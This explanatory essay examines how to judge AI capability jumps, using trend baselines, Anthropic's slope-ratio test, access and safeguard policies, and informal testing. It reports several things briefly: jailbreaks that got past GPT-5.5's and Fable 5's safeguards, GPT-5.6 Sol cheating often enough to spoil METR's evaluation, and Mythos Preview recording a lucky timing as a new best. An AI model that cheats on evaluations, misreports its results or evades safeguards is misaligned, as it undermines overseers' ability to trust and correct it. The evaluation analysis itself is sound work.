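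### A worked example: o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. They were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best earlier model on the index was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.0 and o1-preview 135.8, a gain of 5.8 points in 84 days.

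GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 and which scores 126.2, is a natural starting point for the earlier trend. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score rose by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. At that pace, o1-preview's further gain of 5.8 points would have taken about 1.9 years. It took 84 days, which puts o1-preview about 20 months ahead of the trend.

But the best reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year. At that pace, the same gain takes five months, and o1-preview was only about two months ahead. The table also shows two other baselines.

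| Earlier trend | Points a year | Could an observer have used it in September 2024? | o1-preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | Yes | 20 months |
| Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, to February 2025 | 6 | No | 9 months |
| From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | Yes | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, to June 2026 | 14 | No | 2 months |

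Every row uses the same model and score, and only the baseline changes. The edition of the index has a smaller effect than the baseline. In the older data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and o1-preview 135.2. With those data, the pace before o1-preview is 3.3 points a year and the lead is 16 months. The lead falls to six weeks at the later pace of about 15 points a year, which Epoch AI estimated at the time.

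The later pace is the wrong baseline for deciding whether o1-preview was a jump. Nobody knew it in September 2024, and it consists of o1-mini and the reasoning models that followed. If a model starts a period of faster progress, measuring it against that period will always make it look ordinary. (Strictly, nobody could have done any of these sums in 2024, because Ho and colleagues published the method a year later.)

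Two baselines available at the time remain, and they give 20 months and three months. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, so the average pace since its release includes a long stretch with hardly any progress. Starting from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 leaves that stretch out. However, the best score rose by only 3.5 points between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than the width of the error bars on a typical model from that time, so it would have been hard to tell whether progress had picked up.

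So o1-preview was probably ahead of the earlier trend, but nobody could have said by how much. Epoch AI also calculates a band that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. For a non-reasoning model in mid-September 2024, the band runs from about 127 to 138, and o1-preview is inside it. The full version of o1, released three months later, scored 142.7, more than three points above the top of the band by then. Under AI Impacts' rule, researchers would have started drawing a new trend at that second big gain.

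Researchers date the change differently. Ho and colleagues found that the pace rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, and Epoch AI's own analysis of the older data also put the break in that month. Its newer analysis dates the faster trend to September, with the reasoning models. If April is right, o1-preview was roughly in line with a trend that had already begun. The change may not have a single date. Epoch AI's method looks for one breakpoint, but the organisation acknowledges that real accelerations might be gradual.

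### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic introduced a similar test in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, to help check whether AI was speeding up its own development.

Anthropic first built its own version of the index by combining Epoch AI's public data with its internal results. The combined data covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sources, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

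Next, Anthropic kept only its frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than all its earlier models, and used the best configuration of each. Without this step, a cheap new model could lower the trend even while the best models were improving faster. But the step leaves very few data points, with only eight for the line up to Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview.

Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to these scores, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that progress became twice as fast. Anthropic did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

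The results differ less than these ratios suggest, because the ratio depends on how much time the later line covers. In an invented example, the earlier trend is one point a month, and a new model appears two months after the last one and scores eight points higher, which puts it six months ahead. If the later line starts at the last model, it rises eight points in two months, and the ratio is 4. If it starts four months earlier, it rises 12 points in six months, and the ratio is 2. The model is six months ahead either way, but the second line includes four months of ordinary progress, which lowers its slope.

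Anthropic's results are easier to compare when converted to AI Impacts' terms. Opus 4.5 came out about 4.4 months before Mythos Preview, so a ratio of 1.86 means roughly four months of extra progress. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, so a ratio of 4.3 means between six and seven extra months.

### Checking whether the bend is real

Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed. It also recalculated the whole index for each past release date, using only the data available then, because later results change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. A model that fits the line today might therefore have looked like a break when it was new. If every release looked like a break on its first day, the bend at Mythos Preview would be weak evidence of an unusual jump.

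The company did not publish the ratios that earlier models would have received. It concluded that the curve bent upwards at Mythos Preview, but that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method. That is enough to believe there was some kind of bend, but not to choose between the estimates of 1.86 and 4.3.

False alarms are also a concern. Ho and colleagues tried a similar test on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. At the average rate, if progress sped up in one period out of five and the test caught every case, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. The test can also miss a real change. It requires a ratio of at least 2, so the acceleration of April 2024, at 1.95, fell just short.

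Anthropic's version of the test differs in that the company chose the breakpoints itself and has a much larger set of benchmarks. Its error rate could well be lower, but Anthropic hasn't published one. Ho and colleagues recommend using their test as a prompt for further investigation and combining it with other evidence, which is broadly how Anthropic used its version.

Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's data are too easy for Mythos Preview, so they show that the model is good but not how good. This helps explain the model's wide error bars, which Anthropic calculated by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

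The selection of benchmarks also matters more when few of them are hard enough. Anthropic calls the selection its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable set could have raised or lowered the model's score. It used only the benchmarks it tracks regularly, which prevents it from picking tests to suit the result. But developers may work hardest on the skills they track, which would make progress look faster on their own index than on Epoch AI's.

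### Why one model cannot show a faster trend

When the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it. A straight line can always pass through one new point, so the slope of 67.4 points a year describes a single gain, which isn't enough to tell whether the pace will last.

In the invented example above, the new model scored eight points more than the last one after two months. This may have been a single jump, after which progress will return to one point a month, or progress may have sped up to four points a month. On release day, both explanations fit the data equally well. Six months later, the best score would be 14 points above the old model's under the first explanation and 32 points above it under the second. Even with fairly large error bars, a few more releases would show which was right. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the pace took two to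 three months to detect with moderate noise, provided that all the new models were improving faster.

AI Impacts' history contains both patterns. In 1986 a new superconductor worked at a temperature that the earlier trend would have taken another 26 years to reach, and one in 1987 was 140 years ahead. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Argon flashes put the brightness of artificial light about 1,000 years ahead of its trend, and AI Impacts knows of no other discontinuity in that record.

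Until more models arrive, knowing the cause of a jump can help distinguish a one-off step from a steeper trend. A single research advance or a much larger model than usual could produce a step, while AI systems that made research permanently faster would produce a steeper trend. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's jump to advances by human researchers, which fits a step better. The company also points out that the test is backward-looking. Mythos Preview can't have sped up its own development, and any effect it has on research will show up only in later models.

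### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Some readers of the system card took the largest ratio, 4.3 times the old pace, at face value, which would mean over eight months of progress in two months. Marcus claimed the opposite, that the model was close to the trend on the ECI, based on a graph by Ramez Naam.

Both claims had weak support at the time. The eight-month figure came from the breakpoint that gave the highest ratio. Marcus's claim depended on a score on the public index, and Epoch AI's data still had none for Mythos Preview on 1 September 2026. Placing the model on that index means converting Anthropic's internal scores based on very little overlap.

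A better comparison became possible on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos model. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If Mythos Preview was about as good, we can estimate its lead from this public score. The table compares the score with Epoch AI's trend line for the best models from all companies, and with Anthropic's own pace of 15.3 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. It dates the model either to the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April or to Fable 5's release.

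| Baseline | Date | Expected score | Lead in points | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 7 April | 159.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 months |
| All companies | 9 June | 162.0 | 0.5 | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic only | 7 April | 157.5 | 4.9 | 4 months |
| Anthropic only | 9 June | 160.2 | 2.3 | 2 months |

The April figures are probably a little too high, because Anthropic had two more months to improve the model before releasing Fable 5. Epoch AI also included Fable 5 when it fitted the line for all companies, which pulls the line slightly towards that model.

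Marcus was therefore about right if the question is how far the public frontier had moved by June. His claim is less convincing for Anthropic's own progress in April. Opus 4.6 had been about two points below the line for all companies when it came out, so part of Mythos Preview's gain over it was catching up with competitors. That part matters to someone studying how fast Anthropic is improving, but not to someone asking whether AI as a whole has sped up. (Both questions are about general ability, and an index built only from hacking tests could give a different answer.)

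Anthropic's later figures also suggest a smaller jump than the highest ratio did. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising by 13.6 points a year. That is a lead of about five months, compared with the six or seven implied by "eight months in two". The jump is still substantial for this field. On Epoch AI's index, none of the twelve record-setting models after o1-mini was more than about two months ahead of a line rising from the previous record by 14 points a year.

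Even so, a jump of this size is hard to confirm from a single score. Epoch AI's band for the next record-setting model reached about 164 in early April, so a model with Fable 5's score would have fallen inside it. A model would have needed to be about four months ahead of the trend line for all companies to score above the band.

### Has the faster pace lasted?

Opus 4.7 was one point above Anthropic's old trend line, which is within the error bars. This shows that progress in Anthropic's Opus models had not suddenly sped up, but it can't show whether Mythos Preview made later research faster, because nine days is far too short. Opus 4.7 also didn't change the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so was left out of the test.

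Epoch AI's data now cover a longer period, in which Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026 and Opus 5 scored 161.6 in late July. That is a pace of about 14 points a year, much the same as before. No model had passed Fable 5 in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September. Both facts fit a single step better than a lasting acceleration, but five months of releases, with error bars of two or three points in each direction, can't rule out a moderate acceleration.

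By contrast, METR's study of Anthropic's internal data found that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. The study measured a narrower kind of ability and used evidence that Epoch AI doesn't have, so both results could be correct. The public index gives little sign that progress in general ability has sped up since Mythos Preview, but Anthropic may be making faster progress on the kinds of task that METR examined.

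## How access rules shape the verdict

Epoch AI still had no score for Mythos Preview almost five months after Anthropic announced it, and hardly anyone outside a list of chosen partners could test it. A developer's access policy determines who may test a model, which version they get, which abilities the developer blocks, and what testers may publish. Any of these can make a capability jump look smaller or larger than it is.

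### Who may test

In 2021 and 2022, Google and its sister company DeepMind published papers on some of the largest language models of the time, including Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM, but kept the models almost entirely closed to outsiders. Readers had plenty of benchmark scores but couldn't test the models in ways the researchers hadn't thought of. Gwern expected models of PaLM's size to have new abilities that might go unnoticed because so few people could experiment with the models and discover them by chance.

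Suppose one user in 2,000 would think of trying a particular task. With 100 testers, the chance that at least one tries it is about 5%, and with 10,000 it is over 99%. A small group of testers will therefore tend to miss abilities that no benchmark covers, and so underrate the model.

Who is in the group also matters. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The launch partners were using the model for defensive security work, so outsiders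 could learn a good deal from their reports about software flaws but little about the model's writing or science.

Anthropic covered up to $100 million of the participants' usage. Mythos Preview's listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A test that produces 100 million output tokens would cost $12,500 on Mythos Preview and $3,000 on GPT-5.5, not counting input. A university group might struggle to pay $12,500 even if Anthropic gave it access.

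Developers don't necessarily choose the testers the public would find most useful. In April, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview while CISA, which protects civilian government networks, reportedly had no access, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Access to later models in the series has also been restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

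### Which version they get

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August, and the full model in November. Until then, the public could read OpenAI's samples from the full model but could try only the weaker versions.

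Limited access could lead people to underestimate or overestimate GPT-2. Someone who got rambling text from the first public version might have concluded that OpenAI was exaggerating, although that version had only a twelfth of the full model's parameters. Someone who had only read headlines about a text generator too dangerous to release might have imagined something far more powerful than GPT-2. OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, was also the best of ten attempts, as OpenAI disclosed.

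The staged release eventually let outsiders settle the matter. nostalgebraist, for example, used all four versions and came to regard GPT-2 as a real advance. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks OpenAI's caution was reasonable because it did not know what the model could do.

Microsoft researchers had an early version of GPT-4 months before its public release in March 2023, but OpenAI was still refining the model while they tested it. They described their tests in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) and concluded that one could reasonably view the model as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. In one test, they asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. They repeated the request over about a month, and the drawings improved. Bubeck later said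 in a talk that the drawings got worse again once OpenAI trained the model further for safety.

Critics complained that nobody else could repeat the tests, because OpenAI never released the version tested. That was true of the exact results. The paper's approach was also informal, by its own account, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. But within weeks, anyone with a subscription could try the same kinds of task on the public GPT-4. Success on a task was good evidence for the paper's claim about it, while failure was only weak evidence against the claim, because the public model's safety training might have caused the failure.

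Outside testers still often work with versions that differ from the released one. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints between 2 and 9 April. Both differed slightly from the model that customers got two weeks later. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and the UK's AISI each received a checkpoint that OpenAI considered representative of the launch version.

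An unfinished checkpoint will usually look weaker than the released model because the developer is still improving it. A checkpoint from before safety training may look stronger, as it did with the unicorn drawings. SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released model and report any differences. That is probably the best remedy, although by then most people will have formed their opinion of the model.

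### Which abilities the developer blocks

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public but restricted its hacking abilities. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a small, fast classifier that spots conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks the riskiest answers. People who want fewer restrictions can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which requires an identity check. Two weeks after the release, OpenAI began offering another version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected defenders of critical infrastructure. It took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September, when it released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group the full abilities.

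An ordinary user who asks a model with safeguards to find and chain together several software flaws is mostly testing the safeguards. If the model refuses, an automatic grader will usually record a failure, which makes the model seem less capable than it is.

Claude Fable 5 shows how complicated scoring can become. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. As an invented example, suppose Opus 4.8 can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks, Fable 5 can solve 90%, and the classifier blocks a fifth of the tasks at random. The tester can treat the blocked tasks in three ways.

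| Treatment of blocked tasks | Fable 5's score | Apparent gain over Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Opus 4.8's answers | 84% | 24 points |
| Count them as failures | 72% | 12 points |
| Leave them out | 90% | 30 points |

Leaving out the blocked tasks gives the right answer here only because they are no harder than the rest. In practice, a classifier may well block the most advanced tasks, and then the score on the remaining ones overstates the model's ability. On a benchmark with only hacking tasks, the classifier might block everything. The tester would then either measure Opus 4.8 twice and find no gain, or have nothing left to measure.

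OpenAI switched off the biological content filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model itself still refused many requests. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models once SecureBio corrected for refusals, but it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the result.

Safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks many probably harmless requests to leave a margin for error, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June it added a classifier that flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. Someone who found Fable 5 worse at debugging in July than in early June could have been right about the product even if the underlying model had not changed. Published scores for a model like this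 should include the test date and the share of requests that the safeguards blocked.

The best way to measure ability is to give some testers a version with the restrictions removed. CAISI and AISI both received a second GPT-5.5 checkpoint that refused fewer requests. CAISI used the launch version for its hands-on hacking tests and switched to the second checkpoint when the model refused. GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% (±12.9 points) on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks with five attempts at each, while GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% (±19.8 points). An ordinary customer would have had little chance of reproducing this comparison.

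In June OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It also provided the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that customers don't normally see, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. Reasoning text can help a tester tell whether a model solved a problem or found the answer somewhere. But even with this unusually generous access, METR could not get a reliable time horizon because the model cheated so often.

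### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

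The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

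The withdrawal was very weak evidence of how good Fable 5 was. People could easily have taken it as evidence of a capability jump, since governments don't often order a company to cut off such a widely used product. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the report showed nothing that older models couldn't do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders had only its side's technical account, because the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

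It also interrupted the usual process of judging the model. The public had three days with Fable 5, and after that nobody could confirm or correct the first impressions. Meanwhile, DW reported that OpenAI had received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and on 26 June the company opened Sol only to "trusted partners". METR published its inconclusive results on Sol the same day, when hardly any readers could have tried the model. In the last days of June, the general public could not use the newest model from either company.

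### What testers may publish

Restrictions on publication are harder to allow for than other access restrictions, because readers can't see what is missing. If ten organisations test a model and only the three that liked it publish their findings, the public gets a much better impression of it than the ten testers did.

Developers want customers to see strong results in coding and science. When an ability is dangerous, they may want to play it down to avoid regulation, or play it up to attract attention and justify restrictions. Publication rules therefore probably inflate most ordinary claims about ability, but they could bias claims about hacking or biology in either direction.

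The first Glasswing agreements contained confidentiality terms. Anthropic told Reuters that the partners had asked for them and that there was never a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, called on the company to cancel the terms that stopped partners from responsibly sharing information about vulnerabilities, in a letter included in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

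In May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists regulators, open-source maintainers and the press among those they could now tell. Before that, a partner might not have been free to share its evidence, whether the model had performed well or badly. Some secrecy about unfixed flaws is necessary because publishing them would help attackers, but a partner can report how many flaws a model found, and how many were false alarms, without describing any of them.

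METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

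This disclosure is a good reason to trust what METR did publish. But when an evaluator with such an agreement publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, never ran the tests, or couldn't get approval.

### The case for restriction

Zvi argues for withholding Mythos Preview on security grounds. If anyone with a credit card could use it, he says, attackers would get previously unknown ways into essentially all the software on Earth, whereas a limited release gives defenders time to fix the flaws first. He admits that he is taking Anthropic's word for this. But the argument doesn't depend on the model being a capability jump, because even a model exactly on trend could be dangerous to release if it was the first to make attacks cheap.

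OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.5 is much better for science because anyone can test the model's mathematics, writing or ordinary programming, and only the dangerous abilities are off limits. Epoch AI can score such a model within days. But the policy is safe only if the safeguards work, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert effort. This technique made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

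OpenAI then updated the safeguards. AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. According to OpenAI, its outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that companies should not assess their own work. It did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and the lack of a check by AISI gives no reason to think so, but whether the final safeguards worked was still an important open question on release day.

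Withholding a model does not fully secure it. In April, Anthropic investigated reports that a small private group had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. One member had reportedly got in with a contractor's credentials, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. A security executive said a leak was "bound to happen" with thousands of users across the partner companies.

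Security is a strong reason to keep a dangerous model from the general public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a few independent testers or to stop them from publishing scores. Adding ten careful testers to thousands of users at partner companies increases the risk of a leak only slightly, and nobody can learn to hack from a success rate on a set of hacking tasks. Access rules could therefore hinder scientific assessment much less than they did for Mythos Preview, with little loss of security.

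### Dismissal and exaggeration

When people can't test a model, they tend to fall back on what they already think of the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" for Mythos, and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he was not a neutral judge. Zvi believed Anthropic because the company had demonstrated many bugs in public and won the cooperation of the biggest technology firms, and because a false claim would quickly have backfired. These are good reasons to believe that the model found serious flaws. They are much weaker evidence of how far it was ahead of other models, because a partner can find a tool useful without comparing it with others.

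Initially withholding Mythos from the public was less unusual than Zvi suggested. He called it the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer did not at first release to the public at all, but Google had kept PaLM and several other large models closed, and OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 on the first day.

People both overestimated and underestimated those Google models. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that LaMDA was sentient and published an edited conversation with it. Google and most researchers who commented rejected the claim, but outsiders couldn't question the model themselves to see how easily its answers changed. In the same year Gwern complained that people were underestimating AI because they judged it by poor free translations and automatic captions from old, cheap systems. He thought the gap between those systems and the best models was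 the largest in a long time.

There is only weak evidence about how common this second error is, although people still often say that sceptics have only tried a free or outdated chatbot. Gwern offered no data for his opinion. nostalgebraist's review of GPT-3 is a better-documented case. He judged an unreleased model partly from his experience with older ones and underrated it, but he is one person and had also read the paper closely. A survey that found lower opinions of AI among users of free models would not settle the matter, because people who think little of AI are less likely to pay for it. A researcher could test this by giving a random half of a group the best model for a month and the other half an older one, then asking both halves what the best models can do.

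Opening access can also mislead people about the size of a capability jump. ChatGPT made an enormous impression in November 2022, but Gwern later described it as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT, which customers could already use, with a more convenient web page. Many people were using a modern language model for the first time, so they saw several years of progress at once. Their surprise was reasonable, but it was due more to what they had been able to try before than to how quickly the models were improving that month.

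### New commitments to outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced the same month that it was working with the consultancy Accenture, and on 15 October it described its arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

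Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. As written, these terms are much better than those METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI.

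METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers so far. Evaluators on the middle tier will get less access but, like METR, can publish without the company's approval. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio is on the lowest tier, but Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

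Inside access could particularly help evaluators assess capability jumps. An evaluator who learns how much computing power went into a model could measure a jump against that amount as well as against time. However, Anthropic considers this information commercially sensitive, so METR might be able to publish its conclusion but not the figures behind it.

Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Its choice of Accenture is difficult to reconcile with the independence requirement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant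 business with the companies they assess.

These arrangements are voluntary, as is the accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September, which commits them to outside auditors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, without specifying what that means in practice. In June Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with a large allocation of computing power for tests. Government testers may therefore learn of a jump before anyone else, but the promise doesn't oblige them to publish what they find.

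On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about limits on access and about removed material. Disclosing these limits and removals would be a small burden on developers and would help readers a lot, since a score is much easier to interpret when the tester can say which version it had and what it was not allowed to see.

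OpenAI had not published comparable terms when CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) appeared in October. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of those two employees said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders, and evaluators working inside a company will depend on its staff being willing to talk to them.

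## Judging by use: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and later releases

Once a model is released to the public, thousands of people try it on their own work, and some publish a verdict the same day. These verdicts can overrate or underrate the model. In late 2025 many programmers took weeks to decide how useful Claude Opus 4.5 was, and a few months later Anthropic's staff overestimated how much Mythos Preview had contributed to their research.

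### What trying a model can reveal

Many people who follow AI test new models informally, which they call vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people and found that 82% had done it. Most tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. Nearly all judged whether the answer was correct, but 59% also looked at clarity and 41% at how well it fitted the way they worked. 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. (They were volunteers recruited through social media, and almost half were AI experts, so we can't assume the public is similar.)

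Part of that difference arises because benchmarks mostly use tasks that a program can mark. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, points out that reinforcement learning also helps most on such tasks, so benchmarks concentrate on the abilities improving fastest. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, complains that there are very few good tests of writing, business advice or empathy.

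In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon tests. Progress was still exponential on some abilities, but the models were weaker where the work needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the tests considered none of them useful.

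Long use also exposes faults that a final score can hide. Anthropic gives examples from its staff's daily work with Mythos Preview. One person asked for a technical tutorial, twice told the model to check its facts, and still found errors, including a reliance on a function that the model had made up. In another session, after the model had finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky timing as a new best. A grader that scored only the fastest time would have rewarded this.

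### Why one trial proves little

In *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a Tom's Guide writer describes giving OpenAI's model a single detailed prompt for a website to organise her family. She asked for features that depended on each other, such as a meal planner that produces a shopping list. A test like this can show that the model is able to build such a site, but showing that it is better than the previous model requires giving both the same prompt.

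Even when a tester compares a new model with an old one, trying each once gives very little evidence about which is better. Suppose the new model solves a kind of task 60% of the time and the old one 40%. With one attempt each, the new model succeeds and the old one fails only 36% of the time. They do equally well 48% of the time, and the old model looks better the remaining 16%.

Testers also choose prompts and criteria that suit their own needs. Itzhak and colleagues invented four users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced programmer, and had AI models reword 200 programming problems to suit each user. Other AI models then compared pairs of answers from that user's point of view. In comparisons between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o, one model won 9% of the time for the beginner on the original problems and 94% on the personalised ones. When the problems were reworded but not personalised,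 it won 8% of the time. For the advanced programmer, it won more than 80% of the time with every wording. Real users might be less changeable than AI models imitating them, but the experiment helps explain how two careful people can disagree completely about a release.

Most testers also know which model they are using and have read other people's opinions of it. A tester who expects a breakthrough may give the model harder tasks, forgive its mistakes and try again when it fails, while one who expects it to be overhyped may stop at the first error.

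### How to run a better trial

In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recommends saving tasks that current models fail at and trying them on each new model, a tip he credits to Mollick. He would also like developers to publish prompts that failed on their previous model but work on the new one.

Testing a new model on tasks the old one failed can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 20 tasks. On the first try it fails about 12, and the user saves those 12. A new model with exactly the same ability would then solve about five of them. The user would see an improvement from zero to five only because the old model had been unlucky on some of the saved tasks. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one, several times on each task, corrects for this. Developers'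 lists of newly solved prompts would need the same check.

Blind comparison helps keep a tester's expectations from influencing their judgment. A friend or a short script removes the models' names and shuffles the answers, and the tester picks the better answer in each pair. If the models are equally good, the tester will still prefer the new one in at least seven of ten pairs about 17% of the time, so seven wins are weak evidence that it is better. Nine or more wins happen by luck about 1% of the time. Hiding a model's identity is harder over two days of programming, but a colleague could still switch models without telling the tester when.

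### Claude Opus 4.5 from November to February

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Willison had used a preview in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the weekend before to prepare a new version of his software library sqlite-utils. The model did most of the work on 20 sets of changes across 39 files, including several large reorganisations of the code.

His access ended at 8pm on Sunday, with some work left to do. He went back to the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace. In his launch-day post he called Opus 4.5 an excellent model, but he couldn't say with confidence that his work had revealed a meaningful difference between the two. He also admitted that he had let himself run out of collected tasks that models fail at. The interruption gave him a comparison he hadn't planned, which made his test better than most reviewers' tests.

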